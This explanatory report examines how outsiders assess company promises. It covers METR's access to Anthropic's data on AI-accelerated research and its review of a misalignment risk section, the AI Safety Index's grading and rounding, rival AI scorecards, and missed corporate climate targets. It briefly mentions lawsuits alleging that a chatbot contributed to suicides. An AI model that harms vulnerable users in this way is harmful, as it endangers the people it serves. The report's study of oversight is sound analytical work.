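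Many companies with emissions targets probably have assured data but emissions that are not falling. Among S&P 500 companies with Scope 1 targets, 58% reported flat or rising Scope 1 emissions between 2021 and 2025. If 70% of them had their data assured, as in the index as a whole, then at least 28% fit this description (70% plus 58%, minus 100%). The trend is a warning sign, but some of these companies may still meet their targets, for instance by replacing a large plant just before the deadline.

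Investors don't seem to give assurance much weight, at least for climate risks. Demers and Metzner found that outside assurance did not strengthen the relationship between companies' climate risk data and their market value. Investors may have doubted the reviews or paid little attention to the risk data.

### Asking AI companies about their promises

AI companies have no standard unit of measurement like the tonne of carbon dioxide, and no common accounting rules for a reviewer to apply. Outsiders mostly read public documents, send questionnaires (as the Future of Life Institute does for its AI Safety Index) or write to companies about particular promises.

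In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies that had signed the White House commitments or the AI Election Accord. The accord is a February 2024 pledge about deceptive AI-generated election content. The center asked each company what specific actions it had taken under each numbered commitment, with links to public evidence where available. It told the companies that it would use these replies and their earlier written statements to judge whether they had fulfilled their commitments.

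The replies varied widely in detail. ElevenLabs, which makes voice-generation software, answered the same day by pointing to an update it had already published. The chip designer Arm sent a single paragraph. Google went through the White House commitments one at a time, but some of its evidence was weak. Under information sharing, for example, it cited signing the Seoul commitments, which were themselves a newer set of promises.

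Amazon's reply, from Ellen Schrantz (2025), came 12 days after the deadline and did not follow the numbered list. It covered red-teaming and watermarking in some detail. It described how Amazon protects its customers' data but did not mention protecting model weights from theft, which the security commitment requires.

Letters like these can uncover actions that a search of public documents would miss, and even a vague reply may be informative. However, the Brennan Center asked for statements and public links, so it couldn't inspect a company's security or read its unpublished test results. A careless company with a good communications team could have sent much the same reply as a careful one.

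### What METR found inside Anthropic

In 2026, one outside group, METR, got much closer to the underlying evidence. The non-profit, which tests advanced AI models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. By the autumn, METR had access to extensive internal data.

The question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company had set a threshold of AI letting it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to have taken specific steps to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor its internal AI development. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) Whether the company had reached the threshold therefore affected which precautions it should have in place.

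In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey about the use of AI models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR could also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

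METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", matched its central estimate, but did not show readers how close that estimate was to the threshold or that the company itself thought it might have crossed it. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

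On the same day, 5 November, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Since this estimate describes October, it can't show by itself that a report about July's models was wrong. The difference between the public and private versions is better evidence about that report.

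The researchers had spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The commentator thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys and staff forecasts, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic had previously put the speed-up at 1.7 times in the documentation for one of its public models. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate on the company's own benchmark index to 1.9 times.

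Internal access also showed that some internal evidence can be unreliable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, in informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into them, and because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

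A scorecard based on public documents would have left out most of this. It could have given Anthropic credit for publishing a risk report and recorded the threshold as not yet reached.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that could slow further progress and much of the reasoning behind its estimate that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in research. A summary replaced the detailed description of the data METR had seen. In a few cases, Anthropic had judged information too sensitive to give METR at all.

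METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and explain whether its findings depended on that material. But outside researchers can't repeat the analysis, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Both reasons are credible, and both support withholding the same details, so an outsider cannot tell how much Anthropic withheld for safety and how much to protect its business.

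In a model by de Bettignies and colleagues, some companies behave well and others badly, and only some have measured their own performance. Good companies publish any measurements they have, while bad companies stay silent, hoping to be mistaken for good companies that have no measurements.

In a hypothetical group of 50 good companies and 50 bad ones, if only 20% have measurements, 40 good companies and all 50 bad ones are silent, so 44% of the silent companies are good. If 90% have measurements, only five good companies are silent and the share falls to 9%, so silence suggests that a company is bad.

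This reasoning works fairly well for large companies' emissions, since most large companies now measure them. It works less well for AI safety, where a good company may have a reason to hide its evidence. If half of the good companies with measurements withheld them for security reasons, the share of good companies among the silent ones would rise from 9% to 35%. Companies with something to hide could also use security as an excuse.

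An outside evaluator can reduce this problem by seeing the evidence and telling the public whether the secrecy is justified. How well this works depends on the terms the evaluator works under, and Anthropic has used several different arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of the August report's section on misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) | The internal version of the report | It could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
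| METR's November assessment of research speed | Internal data and staff interviews | It could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
| METR staff working inside the company, announced in October | Internal systems, at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | It cannot veto findings on risks, but can require narrowly defined redactions |
| SecureBio's review of the August report's section on chemical and biological weapons | Information for a narrowly defined investigation | SecureBio needs approval to publish |

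The first review shows that a right of veto does not always lead to censorship. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions. But they worked only from the company's own report, so they had less to reveal.

The newest access terms are the most generous. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware and office space, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material, which gives Anthropic a reason not to redact too much.

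METR is also less financially dependent on the companies it examines than a firm that sells assurance. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back may hesitate to publish a damaging finding. METR's criticism of the August report suggests this pressure did not keep it quiet, but other evaluators may have less public standing and weaker rights to publish.

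## Combining the evidence into one grade

METR spent 11 weeks on one question about one company, whereas the AI Safety Index gives each of nine companies a single letter grade. The grades make the companies easy to compare, but readers need to know how they were produced before using them. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies 35 survey questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

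### From evidence to letters

The institute sorts its 37 indicators into six domains. A reviewer reads all the evidence for a domain, decides how much each indicator should count, and gives each company one letter grade for the domain, without scoring the indicators individually. Each of the seven reviewers grades only the domains that match their expertise.

The institute then converts the letters to numbers on the scale that American universities use. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3. A company's score in each domain is the average of the reviewers' numbers, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

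| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
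| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

"Existential safety" refers to a company's plans and research for controlling future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The top grade in this domain was a D+. The institute writes that no company exceeds a C-, which is true but could suggest that at least one company earned a C-.

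### How rounding changes the grades

Anthropic's overall score can't be calculated exactly from its six letter grades. The letters convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, while the published score is 2.66. They differ because the institute averages the exact domain scores but publishes only the letters.

The institute also appears to always round down. Anthropic's 2.66 is 0.04 short of a B- but earns a C+, and all the overall grades in the last three editions fit the same rule. A C+ in a domain can therefore represent any score from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and Anthropic's six letters are compatible with an overall score from 2.55 to about 2.90. For all nine companies, the published score is higher than the score calculated from the letters, by 0.06 (Google DeepMind) to 0.31 (Z.ai).

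If the institute rounded to the nearest letter instead, six of the nine companies would get a better overall grade. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Only Mistral would fail. Two of the edition's most quotable results, that no company scored above a C+ and that three failed, therefore depend on the rounding rule. Rounding down is a legitimate choice, but few people who see the headlines will know about it.

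A small change in score can change a company's letter grade. In the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31, just above the C+ boundary of 2.3. In summer 2026 OpenAI scored 2.28, and that fall of 0.03 lowered its grade from C+ to C. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade remained a C.

OpenAI would need another 0.02 overall, or 0.12 in a single domain, to regain its C+. Suppose four reviewers graded each domain. If two of them had raised OpenAI's grade in one domain by one step, such as from C to C+, its overall score would have risen by 0.025, which is enough. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) correctly reported a C for OpenAI, although the institute wrote "C+" beside the 2.28 in one passage of its report.

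The ranking can be just as fragile. Z.ai finished one hundredth of a point ahead of Alibaba Cloud, though Alibaba Cloud's letter grades are slightly better. The institute also names OpenAI the leader in risk assessment, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the same C+. Readers can't tell how large that lead is because the institute doesn't publish the domain scores.

### Weights and expert judgement

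The six domains count equally, even though each contains between four and ten indicators. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, one governance indicator would be worth about 4.2% of the overall score and one information-sharing indicator about 1.7%.

Weighting each domain by its number of indicators, using the letter grades in the table, would raise every company's score by up to 0.19 but leave the companies in the same order. Scores would rise mainly because existential safety, where every company does badly, would count for less.

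How each reviewer weighs the evidence is harder to examine. OpenAI did relatively well on safety benchmarks (standard tests of how a model behaves), but bereaved families have sued it, alleging that its chatbot contributed to suicides. A reviewer who cared mostly about the benchmarks might give OpenAI a B for current harms, while one who cared mostly about the lawsuits might give it a D. Their average would be a C, the same as if both had given it a C. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed.

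The institute imposes no fixed weights so that experts can emphasise what they consider most critical. This has advantages over a checklist like the one for the White House commitments, which gave credit for constructive steps regardless of harmful conduct. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, for instance, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops people from criticising the company. Discretion also makes it harder for companies to tailor their answers to the scoring, as they do for CDP, because nobody knows in advance how much a particular answer will count.

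The institute acknowledges that giving reviewers discretion makes grading less consistent, and that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. It chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it names them all. One of them, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and the panel considers companies' positions on regulation when grading. That doesn't make her grades wrong, but a panel of insurers or aircraft-safety engineers might have graded the same evidence differently.

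### What goes into the grade

| Domain | Indicators | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, testing by outsiders, bug bounties |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark results, privacy, watermarking, serious incidents, military work |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Written policies on severe risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy, internal monitoring, safety research, support for outside researchers |
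| Governance | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policies, treatment of staff who speak up |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published technical details, pledges signed, survey participation, incident reporting, positions on regulation |

A single grade combines what a company has done, what it has written and what it has signed. Meta and Z.ai show why it helps to look at the domains separately. Meta has a C- for its safety framework but a D- for current harms, while Z.ai has a C- for current harms and a D- for its safety framework. Someone choosing a chatbot should draw different conclusions from those grades than someone choosing which company's policies to copy.

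Half of the information-sharing indicators concern joining or endorsing something. A company can do well on them by reporting to a G7 scheme, signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, joining the Seoul commitments, answering the institute's survey, and endorsing an October 2025 statement. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company that openly rejected this proposal would lose credit for information sharing even if it published everything it knows about its models.

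Signing commitments can also raise a company's grade in the safety frameworks domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published frameworks, but each received a D-, partly because they had signed relevant commitments and partly because they have dedicated safety teams. xAI has published a framework and received a D, only one step higher.

Military work raises a different problem, because people who agree on the facts may disagree about whether it is harmful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* sensibly points out that the panel's concern about defence contracts is not evidence that military use alone makes a model unsafe.

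Only one of the 37 indicators covers the Seoul commitments, though reviewers also criticised several companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause development. A company that made no promises and ran excellent tests could therefore get a higher grade than one that kept all of its modest promises.

The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It leaves out the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose enough about it, whereas the White House scorecard included it and gave most companies zero on it. The institute also thinks that relying on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the harm AI causes, and that it may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as a company's safety culture.

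### Comparing the four editions

The institute has published the Index four times in less than two years. The table uses the letter grades from IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* for the first edition and overall scores for the other editions.

| Edition | Companies | Reviewers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
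| November 2024 | 6 | 7 | C | D+ or lower | D+ or lower | F | D+ or lower | Not included |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 6 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 | 1.06 | 1.23 | 0.37 |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 8 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 7 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The ranking of the top three companies is the most reliable result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have finished first, second and third in three consecutive editions, with at least 0.2 points between each company and the next, and at least 0.5 between Google DeepMind and fourth place. Those gaps have persisted through several changes to the panel.

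Small changes in a score over time mean much less. Between the last two editions, Anthropic's overall score barely changed, but its letter grades changed in all six domains. It dropped from a B to a C+ in risk assessment and from an A- to a B+ in information sharing, and rose one step in each of the other four. Google DeepMind's overall score fell even though its letter grades improved on balance, with a gain in information sharing that was larger than its loss in safety frameworks. This can happen because the overall score reflects fractions of a grade that the published letters don't show.

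The industry-wide average is also misleading. It fell from 1.56 in winter 2025 to 1.27 in summer 2026, but Mistral joined the Index in between and came last. Among the eight companies in both editions, the average fell only to 1.39. Between editions, the institute also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, to the current harms domain, and two reviewers left while one joined.

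DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in the winter edition and then fell by more than half. Reviewers probably had little evidence and interpreted its absence differently, since DeepSeek's safety practices are unlikely to have improved and collapsed that quickly. In governance, for example, DeepSeek went from a D to an F. Some of the summer 2026 reviewers found little to evaluate there, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at the company. Reviewers could give an F for the lack of evidence or a D for the lack of reported retaliation, even if nothing at DeepSeek had changed.

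Survey participation may partly explain the score changes at two other companies. xAI answered the survey for the winter edition but not for summer 2026, and its score fell by 0.52. Meta answered only for the summer edition, and its score rose by 0.22. Answering the survey is itself an indicator, and the answers also supply evidence for other domains, so a company that stops replying can lose points both for not answering and for the missing evidence. xAI's scandals over sexualised images cannot directly explain its fall, because it already had an F for current harms. But DeepSeek's score fell even further without any change in participation, since it answered neither survey.

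### How two other scorecards rank the same companies

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, rates only the text of companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria and gives a reason for each of the 780 results. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that the paper assessed, and in July 2026 SaferAI updated its online ratings, so the paper's scores are best used for comparing methods.

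The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to the number of people using their products.

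| | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | SaferAI, December 2025 | Transparency Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Safety practice in general | Commitments in published safety frameworks | Disclosure about how companies build, test and distribute models |
| Method | Experts' letter grades | Percentage on 65 weighted criteria | One point for each of 100 indicators |
| Highest | Anthropic, C+ | Anthropic, 34% | IBM, 95 |
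| Lowest | Mistral, F | Cohere, 8% | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
| Order of the five companies in all three | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI |

All three scorecards rank Anthropic first and xAI last among the five companies they all cover. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the Future of Life Institute's team draws on SaferAI's evidence when it prepares material on safety frameworks, so those two scorecards are not fully independent.

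Anthropic's 34% is not comparable with a C+, because SaferAI compares AI companies with industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their risk management. Stelling and colleagues call this an aspirational benchmark. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would score only 51%.

SaferAI also grades each framework as written. A firm commitment earns more than a statement that the company "may consider" something, but a company doesn't lose points for breaking the commitment. The criteria also don't cover whether a threshold is set at a sensible level. The researchers disclose, as a possible conflict of interest, that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

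Outside the five shared companies, the differences are larger. IBM has the highest Transparency Index score on record but isn't in the AI Safety Index, which focuses on developers of the most capable models. DeepSeek failed the AI Safety Index, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave it 32 points, more than twice xAI's total.

The two indexes even conflict on whether some conduct is good. Releasing a model's weights openly earns a company a point for transparency in Stanford's index. In its winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights, since users can then remove the model's safeguards. A company that followed this advice could become safer in the institute's view but lose the point in Stanford's index.

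Trends in the Transparency Index need the same caution as trends in the AI Safety Index. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the researchers had replaced many indicators and made several harder. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Still, some of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

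### Why raters disagree

Investors have faced this problem for years with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, sorted the indicators of six prominent rating agencies into common categories to find out where their disagreements came from. They distinguished three sources:

- **Scope:** the agencies cover different subjects. One might include lobbying, for instance, while another leaves it out.
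- **Measurement:** they assess the same subject differently. One might judge working conditions by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits.
- **Weight:** they attach different importance to the same subject when they combine the results.

Berg and colleagues found that measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement between these agencies, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. Agreeing on the weights would therefore have removed very little of the disagreement, although people who dislike a rating often argue about its weights.

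Nobody has done the same calculation for AI scorecards, but two of them can be compared on their grades for Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI gave Meta's framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%. Stelling and colleagues noted that the AI Safety Index ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, and attributed the difference to the index's wider scope. But in the index's winter 2025 edition, published the same month, Google DeepMind also scored higher than Meta in the safety frameworks domain alone (C+ against D+), where the Future of Life Institute uses the same four headings as SaferAI.

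Differences in weighting can't explain much of that gap either. Of SaferAI's four headings, Google DeepMind beat Meta only on risk treatment (the safeguards a company plans to use), by 27% to 20%. Counting that heading alone would still give Google DeepMind only a modest lead, so most of the gap probably comes from measurement. SaferAI rewarded Meta for explicit commitments and penalised Google DeepMind for discretionary wording, while the institute's reviewers seem to have valued other qualities.

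Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influences its scores on specific subjects. The AI Safety Index may be susceptible to this because the same reviewer can grade a company in several domains. Anthropic has or shares the best letter grade in all six. It may deserve that, but reviewers who already think of Anthropic as the careful company might also read ambiguous evidence in its favour. Outsiders could look for signs of this if the institute released each reviewer's grades, even without names.

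Although rating agencies disagree, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG scores still contain useful information, particularly about the relationship with stock returns. They opposed making all agencies use one method because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. The same argument favours having several AI scorecards, provided that each publishes enough detail for readers to see why it differs from the others.

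More detail will not settle which of them is right. In a later summary of the ESG research, Berg (2025) contrasts ESG ratings with credit ratings, which can be checked against a single measurable outcome. If a borrower with a top credit rating defaults, the rating was clearly too high. No comparable event would show that Anthropic deserved a B- or a C-. Companies' climate targets are easier to judge because each has a number and a deadline.

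## What happened when corporate climate targets fell due

Many large companies set emissions targets due in 2020, the first year for which researchers could collect a large sample of outcomes. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with such targets. Together these companies directly emitted about 2.5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2020, roughly 5% of the world total. The study found that 633 met their targets, 88 missed them, and 320 stopped reporting on them without disclosing an outcome.

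### How the researchers sorted the companies

The data came from companies' answers to CDP, which asks them every year whether they have an emissions target and how much of it they have completed. The researchers kept targets that covered more than 80% of a company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions and ran for more than three years. This excluded minor targets, such as those for a single factory, and all Scope 3 targets. The remaining targets were for an average emissions cut of about 24%.

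They then classified each target by the company's last report on it. The 2021 questionnaire covered 2020, so a company had to mention the target in that questionnaire to disclose a miss.

| Label | Rule | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | The company's last report on the target gives 100% progress or the status "achieved" | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed | The company still reported on the target in 2021 but had not reached it | 88 | 8.5% |
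| Disappeared | The company last reported on the target before 2021 and had not reached it by then | 320 | 30.7% |

A company in the last group might have announced its target in 2016, reported progress in 2017 and 2018, and left the target out of its answers from 2019 on.

A company with several targets counted as failed if any one of them failed, but a company with one achieved target and one that disappeared counted as achieved. The figure of 320 therefore leaves out some companies that let a target disappear. The researchers also excluded companies that stopped answering CDP altogether, because the likely reason was a takeover or similar event. A few of these companies may have stopped answering to avoid reporting a missed target.

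### How many companies missed their targets

Counting only disclosed outcomes gives a success rate of 88% (633 of 721). Jiang and colleagues also checked the companies that did not disclose an outcome, looking at those with absolute targets, which require a cut in total emissions. They compared each company's reported 2020 emissions with the level it had promised and found that 63.2% would have missed their targets.

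If the same share of all 320 disappeared companies missed their targets, that would add 202 misses to the 88 known ones. The total would be 290 out of 1,041, or about 28%, more than three times the disclosed rate.

| Assumption about the 320 disappeared companies | Total misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None missed | 88 | 8.5% |
| 63.2% missed | 290 | 27.9% |
| All missed | 408 | 39.2% |

The middle row assumes that companies with intensity targets missed as often as those with absolute ones. An intensity target limits emissions per unit of output, such as per tonne of steel. A growing company can meet one while its total emissions rise, which would make misses of these targets rarer. But the pandemic reduced output in 2020, which helped companies with absolute targets and may have hurt some with intensity targets, because a factory running below capacity still needs heating. The true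 miss rate could be somewhat above or below 28%.

On the same assumption, 118 of the disappeared companies would have met their targets without reporting it, which would raise the overall success rate from 61% to 72%.

### Why a target might disappear

Some companies had an innocent reason to stop reporting on a target. A company that promised a 20% cut by 2020 might have replaced that target in 2017 with a 50% cut by 2030, and then reported only on the new one. Jiang and colleagues think the companies whose targets disappeared are a mix of these and others that dropped targets they expected to miss.

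On average, companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions about as fast as those that achieved their targets, with no statistically significant difference. However, they were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years, and most of those with absolute targets would have missed them. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020.

Setting a stronger target is also a weak reason not to report progress on the old one, since doing so would take a single line. Investors deciding whether to believe a promise of 50% by 2030 would want to know whether the company had been on course to meet its earlier target of 20%.

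Disappearances also distort comparisons between industries. In the energy sector, 39% of companies had targets that disappeared, the highest share of any industry. Yet the sector seems to have hardly any missed targets, because only two of its companies failed to meet theirs.

### Who found out

The researchers searched for press releases and news articles about the outcomes.

| | Achieved | Failed | Disappeared |
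|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 633 | 88 | 320 |
| Issued a press release about the outcome | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Received media coverage of the outcome | 48 | 3 | 0 |
| Share with media coverage | 7.6% | 3.4% | 0% |

The researchers also found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of these companies acknowledged the miss in their reports, 16 of them in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". Readers of the other ten reports had to compare the target with the result themselves. The remaining 52 companies had disclosed the miss to CDP but did not acknowledge it in their own reports.

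The press covered three failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had already acknowledged them. Journalists rarely covered successes either. If they had covered failures at the same rate, about seven failed companies would have made the news, and chance could explain so small a difference. The same rate would have produced about 24 stories about the 320 disappearances, but there were none. That gap is much harder to explain by chance, and a company that stops mentioning a target makes no announcement for journalists to report.

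The search may have missed some articles, because it required headlines to include words about both the environment and targets and covered nothing after 2021. Even so, probably few people outside the companies knew how the targets had turned out.

Jiang and colleagues found the disappearances by comparing each company's answers in CDP's data from year to year. A scorecard could reveal them too by listing every old target until the company reports an outcome. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that companies announce emissions results on a fixed date, as they do with earnings, so that journalists and investors know when to look.

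### Rewards for promising and penalties for missing

Jiang and colleagues looked for several kinds of penalty. They first examined share prices and trading volumes in the three days around each event that could have revealed a miss: CDP's release of the data to investors on 11 October 2021, the publication of the company's sustainability report, and any news coverage. They found no significant reaction to failed targets.

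They then used a difference-in-differences comparison to test whether companies that missed their targets fared worse than those that met them once the outcomes were known. They compared the number of environmental shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage, and environmental scores from MSCI and Refinitiv. Again they found no significant penalty for missing a target.

The researchers tested whether investors had already reacted when companies first fell behind, had forgiven companies whose targets were very ambitious, had blamed the pandemic, or cared only about industries with high emissions. They concluded that none of these explained the result. The one penalty they found was that companies that missed unambitious targets received lower environmental scores from MSCI than companies that achieved theirs.

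The study is good evidence against a large and immediate penalty, but its tests could have overlooked modest or slow ones. Only 88 companies failed to meet their targets, and only 16 of those were in the United States, the one country covered by the data on shareholder proposals. The annual data also ended in 2021, so they would not show a customer that left in 2023.

Announcing a target, by contrast, brought benefits. The media covered the announcements of 89 companies, compared with the outcomes of 51. After an announcement, a company's long-term media sentiment score rose significantly, as did its environmental scores from both rating providers. Its share price did not react significantly, so the benefit seems to have been mainly reputational.

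Part of this reward may come from raters giving points for having a target. If so, a company could gain points when it sets a target and keep them after missing it. But companies often announce targets alongside other environmental projects, which may account for some of the improvement.

Jiang and colleagues worry that this combination offers companies a "free lunch". They also found that companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental records. Companies may have seen that nobody punished missed targets and begun to make promises they did not intend to keep. A simpler explanation is that the greenest companies set targets first and the others followed.

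FedEx and Kraft Heinz may be exceptions to the lack of penalties. From the day before news of their missed targets to ten days after, FedEx's shares returned 4.2% less than the market's movements would predict, and Kraft Heinz's 5.8% less. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, since other news can move a share price in that time. But if the effect is real, investors penalised companies that admitted missing their targets but not those that kept quiet. FedEx's openness also helped others by drawing attention to the shortage of low-carbon aviation fuel that had held the company back.

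### What an achieved target leaves open

The study did not compare the emissions of the 633 companies that met their targets with those of similar companies that had no target, so it does not show whether having a target led to additional reductions.

A company can choose a target it already expects to meet, perhaps because its local grid is replacing coal with wind. It could also meet a Scope 2 target by buying renewable energy certificates.

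The companies in the sample had higher market values and better environmental performance than other companies that reported to CDP. Many companies never set a 2020 target. Some of them probably made similar emissions cuts anyway, and others might have missed a target if they had set one.

The results also depend on what companies reported about themselves. As a check, the researchers compared the emissions cuts that companies attributed to measures such as energy efficiency and renewable power. Companies labelled "failed" reported smaller cuts than those labelled "achieved", which supports the labels, although these figures were also self-reported. The researchers then checked the "failed" companies' sustainability reports for successes mislabelled as failures. They did not collect reports for the 633 "achieved" companies, so failures mislabelled as successes were more likely to go uncorrected.

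The third limitation the authors give is the pandemic. It may have helped some companies meet their targets by closing offices and grounding flights, while delaying other companies' investments in cleaner equipment. The authors ask whether companies should be able to use a similar shock as an excuse for missing targets in 2030, particularly as climate change makes natural disasters more frequent.

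### Where the 2030 targets stand

Many current targets fall due in 2030. Among S&P 500 companies with Scope 1 targets, 58% reported flat or rising Scope 1 emissions between 2021 and 2025. Tonello puts the equivalent share at 40% for Scope 2 and 62% for Scope 3.

Flat emissions from 2021 to 2025 don't prove that a company will miss its target, because those years may be only part of the time it has to make its cuts, as this invented example shows.

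| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in the target's starting year | 100 (2015) | 100 (2021) |
| Emissions in 2021 | 55 | 100 |
| Emissions in 2025 | 55 | 100 |
| Target for 2030 | 50 | 50 |
| Cut still needed | 5 | 50 |

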